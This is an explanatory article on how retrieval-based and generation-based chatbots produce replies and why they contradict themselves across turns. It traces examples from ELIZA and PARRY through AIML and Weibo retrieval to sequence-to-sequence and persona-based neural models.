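# Retrieval-Based and Generation-Based Dialogue Systems and the Problem of Consistent Answers Across Turns

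## Selecting a reply, writing a reply, and what counts as consistent

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, describe one they trained at Google on film subtitles. When a person asked it "what is your job?", it replied "i'm a lawyer". When the person then asked "what do you do?", it replied "i'm a doctor".

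A chatbot's memory of its earlier answers is separate from the way it produces replies, and a system can lack the first whether it selects its replies or composes them. People often confuse the two when explaining such slips. A common explanation is that the program does not remember its earlier answers. Another is that it composes its replies afresh, as this one did, instead of picking them from a ready-made stock, which might make it more likely to contradict itself.

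### Two ways to produce a reply

A turn is one message by one party, and the transcript is the visible record of the turns so far. The context, c, is everything the system receives as input when it produces a reply. It may be the latest message alone or the whole transcript, sometimes with a description of the chatbot's persona, the character it is supposed to play.

A retrieval-based system holds a fixed set of replies, the candidate pool R. It gives each reply r in the pool a score s(c, r) for how well r would follow the context c, and returns the highest-scoring reply word for word. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives a very simple scoring rule, xᵀAy, where x is a list of numbers representing the message, y is a list representing the candidate reply, and the matrix A sets how much each pairing of a number in x with a number in y counts. Scoring a large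 pool carefully is slow, so systems generally work in two steps, as *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) describes. A fast, rough search cuts the pool down to a few candidates, and a neural network then ranks those more finely. The replies are fluent, but the candidates exist before the conversation does, which makes it hard for the system to use everything in the context, according to the survey *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024). If no stored reply fits, the system still returns the one with the highest score.

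A generation-based system has no such pool. It works in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at its core is a language model, a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example only four words can follow: "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, about 0.34. A whole reply y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, gets its probability in the same way:

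p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the context and the reply's earlier tokens. The last token is a special marker that ends the reply. Because the system builds the reply one token at a time, it can produce sentences that nobody stored.

The formula does not specify how the system picks each token. In greedy decoding, the system always takes the most likely token, so the same model with the same context gives the same string every time. Large language models more often use sampling, in which the system draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 draws out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a raw score, and the system divides these scores by the temperature before converting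 them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10 it falls to 0.27, just above the 0.25 that four equally likely words would each have. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that even at temperature 0, replies to a given prompt are "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. Google ignores any temperature a developer sets for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and later models.

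The system could call itself a lawyer and then a doctor without any random sampling. Vinyals and Le describe a greedy procedure, which feeds the predicted token back in at each step and involves no randomness. Although the two questions mean the same thing to a person, the model received them as different strings of tokens, and the most likely reply to one need not agree with the most likely reply to the other.

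### What the system can see

Apart from c, a system that selects replies uses only its pool and scoring rule, and a system that writes them uses only its trained model. None of these change during a conversation. Sampling adds chance, but a random draw carries no information about earlier turns. An earlier answer can therefore affect the next one only if c contains it, either as text or in some condensed form. In both kinds of system, "seeing" or "remembering" an earlier answer means only that c contains it in one of these forms.

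A system that only selects existing replies can contradict itself just as the film-subtitle model did. Suppose its pool contains "I'm a lawyer", "I'm a doctor" and "Fine, thanks", collected from three different people, and it scores them against the latest message only. For "what is your job?" the replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the system returns "I'm a lawyer". For "what do you do?" they score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, so it returns "I'm a doctor".

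Some systems that select replies use only the current message, while others also use earlier turns, and the same is true of systems that write replies. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of selection single-turn matching and multi-turn matching. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) describes a multi-turn system in which a neural network ranks candidate replies given a persona and the conversation so far. Vinyals and Le trained a model that writes replies on film subtitles, predicting each line from the one before it, but they note that the input could instead be the whole conversation up to that point. Most present assistants use earlier turns when they write a reply. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service through which developers reach Claude models keeps nothing between requests by default, so the developer sends the full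 conversation each time.

| | Earlier answers are not in the context | Earlier answers are in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Selects a stored reply** | Single-turn matching, as Chen and colleagues describe it: the score depends on the current message only | The ranking network of Welleck and colleagues: the score depends on a persona and the conversation so far |
| **Writes a new reply** | The film-subtitle model of Vinyals and Le, with one preceding line as input | A Claude model that receives the full conversation with each request, as Anthropic describes |

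Systems in the right-hand column can take their earlier answers into account, but they may still contradict them, since a scoring rule or a language model can receive an earlier answer as input and give it almost no weight. Systems in the left-hand column can also avoid contradictions in some cases. For example, if every reply in the pool that mentions a job says "lawyer", a system that receives only the latest message will never claim to be a doctor.

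The one real difference between the rows is that a generation-based system always conditions on the part of the reply it has written so far, because each factor in the formula depends on the tokens already chosen. It can therefore keep a long sentence coherent and still contradict the previous turn.

### What counts as consistent

Welleck and colleagues define a consistency error as an utterance that contradicts one of the speaker's previous utterances. "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog" contradict each other logically. "I am a lawyer" and "I am a doctor" do not, because a few people are both. To cover such cases, Welleck and colleagues also count two utterances as contradictory if the same persona is unlikely to produce both.

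A self-contradiction is a reply that cannot be true together with the system's earlier replies, or that would not come from the same speaker. A system is consistent in a conversation if it produces none. The first condition is logical, but the second requires judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about it. Including it still seems worthwhile, because a purely logical definition would not cover the exchange that made people complain.

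*ToolTurns* (2026), a test for assistants that call outside programs, uses a different definition. It checks whether the assistant reuses facts it has already stated without changing them and avoids contradicting itself. This is closer to the logical half, and it suits prices and dates better than personalities. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other meanings researchers have given "consistency", including logical coherence when someone rephrases a prompt, faithfulness to a persona, retention of facts over a long conversation and stable moral values. A system could do well on one of these and badly on another.

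Consistency is different from repetition. A chatbot that says "I'm a lawyer" and, ten turns later, "mostly I draft contracts" is consistent, though the two answers share almost no words. A chatbot that answers "yes" to both "are you married?" and "are you single?" repeats itself exactly but contradicts itself. A program that compares only the wording of two answers will therefore mistake some consistent answers for contradictions and miss some contradictions.

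Consistent answers can still be false. When someone asked the film-subtitle model how many legs a spider has, it replied "three, i think". Had it given that answer every time, it would have been consistent and wrong. A strict contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is false, even if the reader cannot tell which, but agreement does not show whether either is true. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which deals with simulated interviewees for mental-health interviews, notes that a clinical claim with no support in the patient's profile may stay the same through all the turns that follow. It therefore separates fidelity to the profile from consistency within the dialogue. The distinction matters most when a chatbot talks about itself. The 2015 program had no job, so both of its answers were literally false. It also had no assigned persona to check them against, so a reader could assess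 only whether they agreed.

Some changes of answer are improvements. Suppose an assistant says that a museum opens at nine, the user pastes in a notice that gives ten, and the assistant now says ten. The answers contradict each other, but sticking to nine would be worse. In a justified revision like this one, something that entered the conversation after the first answer gives a reason for the new one, and the system makes clear that the new answer replaces the old. The reason may be a fact from the user, a fresh search result, or a calculation error that the system now points out. Read by itself, the requirement in *ToolTurns* that facts come back unchanged rules out such revisions.

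All of this concerns consistency within a single conversation. A system can have that without giving the same answer to different users, or to one user on different days, and vice versa. A greedy system that sees only the latest message tells everyone who types "what is your job?" that it is a lawyer for as long as nobody alters the model, but it may tell the same user one question later that it is a doctor. A system that samples its replies and sees the transcript can say it is a lawyer on Monday and a doctor on Tuesday, yet keep to one answer throughout each day's conversation. Whatever a model has picked up during a conversation vanishes when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, unless something supplies it again.

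Three short dialogues show where the definitions strain.

In the first, a chatbot says it is looking forward to going to a basketball game at the weekend and, a few turns later, says it does not like attending sporting events. Welleck and colleagues, who give this example, count it as a contradiction. Both statements could be true, since people sometimes go to games for a friend's sake. But without a hint of such a reason, they sound like different speakers, so the second half of the definition applies. If the chatbot had added that its daughter was playing, they would sound like the same speaker.

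In the second, a chatbot says it was born in 1990, later that it is three years older than its sister, and later still that its sister was born in 1985. The three replies cannot all be true, but any two of them can, so a test that compares replies two at a time will find nothing wrong. Welleck and colleagues knowingly accept this limit. They assume that every contradiction lies within a pair of sentences and leave aside relationships that take more than two to express. The third reply is still a self-contradiction, because it conflicts with the earlier replies taken together.

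In the last example, a chatbot says a pharmacy closes at six o'clock. The user types "are you sure?", and the chatbot apologises and changes the time to eight. On the definition above, the chatbot has contradicted itself, even if the pharmacy does close at eight. The apology makes the change look like a justified revision, but the user expressed doubt without giving any information about opening hours, and the chatbot mentions no new source and no mistake in its first answer.

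## Chatbots built on stored replies, 1966 to 2014

For most of the half-century after 1966, chatbots worked from text that a person had already written. At first the program's author wrote the replies. From the late 1990s, some developers instead collected them from other people's conversations, which gave their systems far more replies to choose from. Whether a chatbot's answers are consistent across turns depends on who wrote the replies, how the system finds them and what it keeps from one turn to the next, even though each stored reply reads the same every time it is returned.

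### Replies written by hand

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum created at MIT in the early 1960s, was by most accounts the first chatbot. In *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Lane, Hay and colleagues describe how they found a printout of nearly all the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got the program running again. ELIZA follows a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script makes it respond roughly as a psychotherapist would.

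Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which rank above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two, "I" and "everybody". If the program based its reply on "I", it might type "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so Weizenbaum ranks that word higher, and the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of".

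The winning keyword leads to a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting up the sentence. Each decomposition rule has several reassembly rules, which build a reply from the pieces. Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". The program first swaps the pronoun, which gives "I are very helpful". It then tries the pattern "(0 I remind you of 0)", where 0 stands for any number of words, and finds no match. The pattern "(0 I are 0)" does match, and the final 0 picks out "very helpful". A reassembly rule puts a stock phrase in front of those words to produce the reply "What makes you think I am very helpful".

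ELIZA is not exactly a retrieval-based or a generation-based system. It stores frames instead of whole replies and fills them with the user's words, but a person wrote every frame and the program uses no probability model.

ELIZA keeps very little between turns. For each decomposition rule, it keeps a counter of the last reassembly rule used, so that it goes through all of them before repeating one. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, a memory rule also transforms a copy of the sentence, using one of four patterns picked at random, and puts the result in a queue. When a later message contains no keyword, the program may print the oldest sentence in the queue and delete it. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here". Many turns later the user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that is connected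 with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here".

The queue is a limited form of memory that covers only the user's side of the conversation. The counter records which frame the program used last, but not the finished sentence. According to Weizenbaum, ELIZA discards everything the user types except the few sentences in the queue.

ELIZA avoids contradicting itself by claiming almost nothing. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a therapist can pretend to know next to nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", nobody concludes that the therapist has never heard of boats. *Filter, Rank, and Transfer the Knowledge* (Jafarpour and Burges, 2010) includes a conversation in which the user asks ELIZA when it was born, and it replies "We were discussing you, not me." Because ELIZA never gives a date of birth,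 it cannot later give a different one. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version would detect contradictions in what the user said. If someone said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program should guess that he was widowed or divorced.

PARRY played the patient, so it could not avoid personal questions as easily. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave it the biography of an imaginary paranoid man, a single 28-year-old post office clerk with no brothers or sisters. After a quarrel with a bookmaker, he fears that the underworld is after him. Most of his replies are stored in full, but for some the program inserts a topic into a stored sentence.

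Between turns PARRY keeps three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale that runs up to 20. When a remark raises fear or anger, the new level is:

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The rise is a fraction that depends on the remark. An insult with a rise of 0.2 adds 4 points when anger is at 0 but only 2 when it is at 10. A rise in anger or fear also raises mistrust. After each exchange anger falls by 1 and fear by 0.3, while mistrust falls by only 0.05. These numbers affect which replies the program can select. It gives an ordinary answer to a question about the patient's job when fear is low, but when fear is high it asks why the interviewer wants to know, and in extreme cases it ends the interview. A compliment calms the patient only if mistrust is not already high.

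The three numbers carry over the mood of earlier turns but not their content. PARRY also stores the current topic, and when one of its answers mentions a topic connected with the delusion, it marks that topic as mentioned for the rest of the conversation. It works through the delusions in a fixed order, so an interviewer who keeps asking hears the story move forward. PARRY therefore has a record of its own answers, which ELIZA did not have, but the record covers only the subject the program was built to talk about.

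Richard Wallace started the chatbot ALICE in 1995. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, he puts its stock of replies at about 41,000 entries, compared with about 200 for ELIZA. More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. Each entry in his markup language, AIML, is a category, which pairs a pattern to match the user's message with a template for the reply. Patterns can contain wildcards that stand for any words. A template can also redirect a message to another category. For example, it can turn "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?", so the author writes only one reply for both questions.

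AIML offers three ways to carry information from one turn to another or from one template to another:

- A tag called "that" matches the last sentence of the bot's previous reply. If the bot has just asked "Do you like movies?" and the user types "yes", the tag lets it answer "What is your favorite movie?" Without the tag, the bot would have no idea what the user was agreeing to.
- Tags called "set" and "get" store a value and fetch it again later. The program keeps these values separately for each user, and they can hold a name, say, or the person that "he" currently refers to.
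- Fixed properties of the bot, such as its name and age, stand outside the conversation. Templates can insert them but cannot change them.

The "that" tag covers only the previous sentence. Wallace did not consider this much of a limitation because, in his experience, most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that a good reply needs only the current message. That may be true of small talk, but it is less convincing when a user asks where the bot lives, chats about something else and then asks about the weather there.

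ChatScript, a scripting language that Bruce Wilcox released around 2010, saves a file for the user after each exchange. The file holds the script's stored variables and facts, recent messages from both sides, and a record of which rules have already produced a reply. ChatScript loads the file when the user's next message arrives, so a script can react to an answer from many turns or even many days earlier if its author wrote a rule for that. By default, ChatScript also retires a rule once it has produced a reply. This prevents repetition, but a user who asks the same question twice may get the second answer from a different rule, so the author has to make sure that the two answers agree.

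### Replies taken from other people's conversations

Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, which went online in 1997, and its successor Cleverbot don't need an author to write their replies. They save what people type and later reuse those lines with other people, choosing one that someone typed at a similar point in a conversation. The choice is based on the recent conversation as well as the latest message. But the saved lines come from a huge number of strangers, each with their own name, age and home town, including users who insisted that they were human. Vinyals and Le later compared their neural model with Cleverbot.

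Jafarpour and Burges drew their pool from more than two million public Twitter conversations and a smaller set of blog posts with comments. A fast filter first discards most of the pool, keeping replies whose content words tend to follow those of the message. Earlier versions, which used grammar or all the words, kept choosing short, bland replies that would follow almost anything. A ranker then narrows the pool further using 300 features, such as whether the message is a question and whether its words are related to those of the reply, and a classifier makes the final choice. To supplement the noisy Twitter data, the classifier's training used about 800 labelled pairs from an online game in which people pressed "like" or "dislike" on suggested replies or typed a better one.

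The ranker was trained to tell real replies from replies picked at random, which proved very hard. When about nine in ten pairs were random, calling every pair random would have been wrong 9% of the time, and the ranker's error rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower. Many Twitter replies, such as the common "lol", would fit almost any message, so Jafarpour and Burges doubted that even people could often spot the real one.

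Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, simplified the task to a single message and a single reply. They collected 38,016 posts and 618,104 comments from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and stored each comment together with the post it answered. Given a new message q, the system scores every candidate pair of a stored message p and its reply r as a weighted sum:

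score(q, (p, r)) = ω₁Φ₁ + ω₂Φ₂ + …

Each Φ measures how well the pair suits q, and each ω is a weight the system has learned from labelled examples. The system returns the r of the highest-scoring pair. One of the simplest measures compares q with the stored message, and another compares q with the stored reply. Both weight words by TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency), a standard method in search engines.

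TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word. In a common version, the number for a word is how often it occurs in the text multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones. To compare two texts, the system multiplies their lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result, called the cosine similarity, is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words with a nonzero weight.

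Suppose a pool holds only three pairs, and a user asks "where is your home". A word that occurs in one of the three stored messages gets the weight ln(3/1), about 1.099, and a word in two of them gets ln(3/2), about 0.405. The question shares "is", "your" and "home" with the stored message "which city is your home". The squared weights of these words add up to 1.099² + 0.405² + 1.099², or about 2.58. The two lists of weights have lengths of 1.95 and 2.23, so the similarity is 2.58 / (1.95 × 2.23), about 0.59. The table gives this score and the others, as well as the scores for a second wording of the question.

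| Stored message | Stored reply | Score for "where is your home" | Score for "where do you live" |
|---|---|---|---|
| where do you live | In Leeds. | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| which city is your home | In Lisbon. | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| do you like your job | Most days. | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Neither question shares a word with any stored reply, so also comparing the questions with the replies would change nothing. The system answers the first question "In Lisbon" and the second "In Leeds."

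Ji and colleagues tested the full method on 422 messages. People had labelled about 30 candidate replies to each message as suitable or unsuitable. When the method ranked candidates using only measures that compare the new message with the reply, its top choice was suitable 49% of the time. Adding measures that compare the new message with the stored message raised this to 57%, and the complete set of measures reached 64%. Later systems replaced most of these measures with neural networks.

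### Whether stored replies keep a chatbot consistent

Stored replies largely do keep a chatbot consistent when a single author writes them from a single biography. PARRY's data give the patient one age and one job. The program also treats "work" and "occupation" as the same topic, so an interviewer who asks about either is told about the post office. In AIML, redirection lets different wordings of a question lead to the same reply, provided the author has thought of them. Fixed properties help even when many people write templates, because every template that inserts the bot's age inserts the same number.

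Answers can become inconsistent when the program fails to match a question to its stored entry. Colby and colleagues worried that PARRY would answer yes, no or evasively to a question it had not recognised, if that question mattered for the diagnosis. A "yes" to an oddly worded question about brothers and sisters could contradict PARRY's stored biography, even though the biography itself is consistent.

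Replies pooled from many speakers lack the consistency of a single author. The Weibo collection averages about 16 replies per message, mostly from different people. Among the comments Ji and colleagues show on a post about watching the sunset in Hawaii, one person is still writing code in the lab, another is stuck at an airport eating chips, and a third is watching the sunset too. For "How is the weather in Seattle?", the candidates suggested by Jafarpour and Burges's system include "perfect weather for a day off" and "rain falling , thunder storming , lightning striking". Each was presumably true for the person who wrote it. Picking better replies does not prevent such contradictions, because each reply is reasonable on its own.

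Such a pool would do less harm if every version of a question led to the same entry, but matching by words does not ensure this, as the Leeds and Lisbon example shows. In Ji and colleagues' tests on real data, one message describes a boat rowing into the sunset near Sicily and ends with "Good night". Two suitable replies, originally written about sunsets in Zurich and Paris, ranked only 22nd and 25th out of 30 because they shared no words with the message. They rose to third and fourth after Ji and colleagues added a model that had learned which words tend to go together. A matcher of this kind should lead more rewordings of a question to the same entry. If several people's answers all match well, though, a small change of wording can still change which one is selected.

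Ji and colleagues' score ignores the conversation history. The features that Jafarpour and Burges spell out for their ranking compare a candidate reply with the latest message, although Ji and colleagues describe the ranking as using all the information in the context. The five earlier messages that Jafarpour and Burges mention appear in the online game, to show players what the chat is about. Cleverbot does match on recent lines, which should help it stay on the subject. But finding a reply that followed a similar conversation doesn't check whether that reply agrees with what the bot has already said.

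Ji and colleagues asked for "logic consistency" when they labelled replies, meaning consistency with the user's message. Their system often failed at this. For example, when a user wrote that a certain Wang Fengyi was not his grandfather, it retrieved a reply expressing surprise that he was. Each test consists of one reply, with no earlier reply for it to contradict, so the 64% result is not evidence about self-contradiction.

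### The price in coverage

Developers of hand-written chatbots handled messages that fitted no stored reply partly by writing more replies and partly by having the chatbot change the subject. Wallace relied on people being fairly predictable. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words in messages to ALICE, and each had, on average, just under two possible next words. It was therefore effective to write replies for the most common messages first, then read the logs and write new categories for messages that had matched only a wildcard.

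Even so, Wallace reports that a significant share of messages usually matched only the last category, which accepts any input. Its template picks a random line, such as "What's your sign?", to steer the user back to a topic the bot can handle. Other defaults are only slightly more specific. A user who types "I need help" followed by anything else gets "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" Such questions make no claims, so they cannot contradict anything, but they also do not answer the user.

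PARRY's paranoid character made its failures to recognise a question easier to forgive. When this happens, the program may continue its story about the Mafia, and an interviewer can take that for the rigidity of a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf, in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, found that psychiatrists and computer scientists could not tell the program from real patients. In a chatbot meant to be a helpful shop assistant, the same behaviour would look like a fault.

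Even a very large collection of stored replies did not reliably yield suitable answers. Ji and colleagues' system chose from more than 600,000 message-reply pairs and ranked an unsuitable reply first for 36% of the test messages. The test messages came from the same collection as the pairs, so the system would probably have done worse on messages from elsewhere. Jafarpour and Burges's system, which had a far larger collection, offered "you work late" as a candidate reply to "I play football a lot".

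A stored reply is sometimes wrong in only one detail. When a Weibo user wrote that Professor Wang would be teaching a course on language processing, Ji and colleagues' system returned a reply expressing a wish to attend Professor Li's. Changing the name would have fixed the reply, but a system that returns stored text unchanged cannot do that. Jafarpour and Burges saw retrieval as a first step towards a system that would edit the sentence it found. They expected that a compelling chatbot would probably have to generate its own content, using models of the user, the world and the conversation.

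## The first neural generators and their contradictions, 2011 to 2016

In 2010, Jafarpour and Burges predicted that a compelling chatbot would probably have to generate its own content. A year later, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan built a system that wrote replies to Twitter posts, described in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (2011). They used translation software, with the posts as the source language and people's replies as the target language.

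### Replying as translation

A reply often parallels the message before it. When someone on Twitter wrote that the soup they were making smelled gorgeous, someone else replied that it probably looked delicious too. "Looks" corresponds to "smells" and "delicious" to "gorgeous", a little as French words correspond to English ones.

The system holds a table of paired phrases, each at most four tokens long, such as "wish me luck" and "good luck". It builds a reply from phrases paired with parts of the post, searching for the combination with the best total score. The score is higher for phrases that often go together and for results that read like an ordinary reply. The system therefore composes text from a probability model, as a generation-based system does, but in phrases instead of single tokens.

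Ritter and colleagues had to adapt the translation software. The words most strongly associated with a post are its own, so with default settings the software answered the soup post with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" To reduce this repetition, they removed phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other and penalized shared words. Individual words were also hard to match, as the software found about 14 dependable links per sentence pair in French-English news but only 1.7 on Twitter. The researchers therefore gave up on linking single words and kept the five million phrase pairs with the strongest statistical association.

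For each comparison, three people read each of 200 posts and picked the better of two replies. In 64.5% of cases, the majority preferred the translation system's reply to that of a retrieval-based system that searched for a similar stored post. The figure was 59.3% against a retrieval-based system that searched for a similar stored reply, and 14.5% against replies written by people.

These comparisons did not test consistency. Ritter and colleagues used only the first two messages of each of their 1.3 million conversations, and they aimed to produce any reply that fitted the post, whatever the context. A system like this replies only once, so it has no earlier reply to contradict.

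*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, describes a further limit of the translation method. The method works for the few messages whose words map neatly onto the words of a reply, but it usually fails when the reply depends on what the whole sentence means.

### The sequence-to-sequence model

The next method also came from translation. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) proposed a pair of neural networks, an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes another. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used such a pair to translate whole sentences from English into French. Applied to conversation, the model works as follows:

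1. The encoder reads the message one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and after each token it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the token: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
2. After the last token, the hidden state is a vector v (a vector is a list of numbers) that stands for the whole message. In the translation model it had 8,000 numbers, however long the sentence was.
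3. The decoder starts from v and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the reply.
4. The system picks a word and feeds it back to the decoder, which updates its own hidden state and gives probabilities for the next word. This continues until the system picks the marker that ends the reply.

The probability of a whole reply is the same product as for any generation-based system, with v in place of the context.

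Both networks are usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep, how much of the new token to let in and how much to pass on. Simpler networks of this kind have trouble learning connections between words that are far apart. The "memory" is what the network carries from token to token while it processes a text, not a record of the chatbot's earlier replies.

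Researchers train the model on pairs of messages and real replies, adjusting its parameters to raise the log probability of the real replies. During training, the decoder receives the real previous word at each step instead of one it has picked.

The system can pick words by greedy decoding or by beam search, a more thorough method that keeps several unfinished replies at once. Beam search extends each one with every possible word, discards all but the most probable results, and finally returns the best complete reply. Neither method involves chance.

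Conversation allows many more good outputs for each input than translation, which allows only a few. In *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, Shang, Lu and Li (2015) trained an encoder and decoder on 4.4 million pairs of posts and replies from Weibo, where each post had about 20 different replies. When someone posted about eating a fish sandwich, one user objected that it was only 11 in the morning, another said it sounded yummy and a third asked which restaurant it came from. A model trained on such data has to spread its probability over many replies that have little in common.

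It still produced better replies than the older methods. Five people rated replies to 110 test posts and found 39.3% of the best neural version's replies suitable, compared with 29.8% for retrieval and 5.6% for translation software. Shang and colleagues ran the translation software with its default settings, without the changes that had stopped it from repeating the post, which may explain why it did worse than retrieval here but better in 2011. Their data also had only one message and one reply per conversation.

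### A model trained on film subtitles

Vinyals and Le trained two sequence-to-sequence models. One learned from about 30 million tokens of computer helpdesk chats. The other, whose replies identified it first as a lawyer and then as a doctor, learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles, each paired with the sentence before it. Subtitle files do not clearly show who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that consecutive sentences came from different characters. As a result, some of the "replies" in the training data were spoken by the same character as the sentence before.

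They used perplexity to measure how well the models predicted unseen text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual tokens, so lower is better. If a model gives the two tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the geometric mean is √0.1, about 0.32, and the perplexity is about 3.2. The subtitle model reached 17, which means that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, reached 28. On the helpdesk chats, the neural model reached 8 and the n-gram model 18.

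Perplexity does not measure whether people like the replies, so Vinyals and Le also asked the neural subtitle model and Cleverbot the same 200 questions. Four judges compared the two answers to each question, and a result counted if at least three agreed. They preferred the neural model on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, called 20 ties, and disagreed on the other 23. They judged each question separately, so a bot could have done well even if it gave a different age or job in every answer.

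In some of the sample conversations, the subtitle model sounds like one person. It gives its name as Julia, its date of birth as July 20th, 1977, and its sex as female. It also answers "i'm a leader" to both "are you a leader or a follower?" and "are you a follower or a leader?" But its answers about its job do not agree. Vinyals and Le list inconsistency as a common failure, which they say they expected given how simple the model and the data were.

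Vinyals and Le put the same two questions about work to Cleverbot, which replied "I work in mental health" to one and "I have no job" to the other. They call Cleverbot rule-based, but it reuses lines that people have typed. A system that returned stored text therefore contradicted itself on the same two questions as one that generated its replies. We can't tell from one pair of questions which kind of system contradicts itself more often, but we can tell that a system can contradict itself without generating new text.

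### The most likely reply as a consensus

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) collected more failures of this kind from a model they had trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The model gave its home as Los Angeles when asked where it lived now, Madrid when asked in which city, and England when asked in which country. In other answers it was born in Canada, came from England and grew up in Texas, which is possible but unlikely. It gave its age as 16 when asked "How old are you?" and as 18 when asked "What's your age?" It gave its major as psychology, but its answer about what it had studied in college was English literature.

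Their explanation is that such a model selects the most likely reply, which is in effect a consensus of all the people in the training data. The mathematics of training supports this. Suppose a share qₐ of the speakers in the data give the answer a to a certain question, and the model gives that answer the probability pₐ. Training tries to maximise the average log probability of the real answers:

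Σ qₐ log pₐ

This sum is largest when pₐ = qₐ for every answer. An ideally trained model therefore reproduces the proportions in the data, and a decoder that finds the most probable reply returns the most common one. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives the example of a model that may answer 23, 27 or 40 when asked its age, because different people in the data gave those answers.

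The most common answers to several questions need not all be true of any one person. Suppose the data contain 100 speakers, of whom 30 live in London and 10 live in each of seven American cities. The most common city is London, with 30 speakers, and the most common country is the United States, with 70. A model that has learned both distributions perfectly and gives the most common answer to each question will name London as its city and the United States as its country. More data from the same population would not prevent this contradiction, and neither would a better understanding of the two questions.

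Early generators often avoided such clashes by giving bland replies. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the replies that a model trained on subtitles rated most likely. For "How old are you?" the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log probability per token of −0.79. Actual ages scored much lower, with "Twenty-five" at −1.64, "Five" at −1.66 and "Eight" at −1.71. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so the model learns to give it a high probability after all of them, and the specific answers to each question share the rest.

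To bring up more interesting replies, the 2015 paper proposes scoring each reply T to a message S in a different way:

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The second term lowers the scores of replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets how strongly. This made the replies more varied, but it probably also gave these systems more opportunities to be inconsistent. A chatbot that states its age can give a different age later, while one that says "I don't know" to everything cannot easily contradict itself, for much the same reason that ELIZA could not.

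### Giving the model a speaker

If the training data mix many speakers, one remedy is to tell the model who is speaking. Li and colleagues did this in their 2016 paper by giving each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector vᵢ. The decoder receives this vector at every step, together with its previous hidden state and the previous word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, vᵢ)

Training adjusts each user's vector, along with the rest of the model, to predict that user's replies better, without any labels for age or home town. Users who reply in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so the model can fill gaps in one user's data from the replies of similar users. For example, if two users sound British but only one has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for the other.

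The model has to receive the vector at every step because a single word late in the reply can determine the answer. After "I live in", a model without the vector would tend to continue with the most common place in the data. The vector of a user who resembles people who mention England makes "England" more likely at that point.

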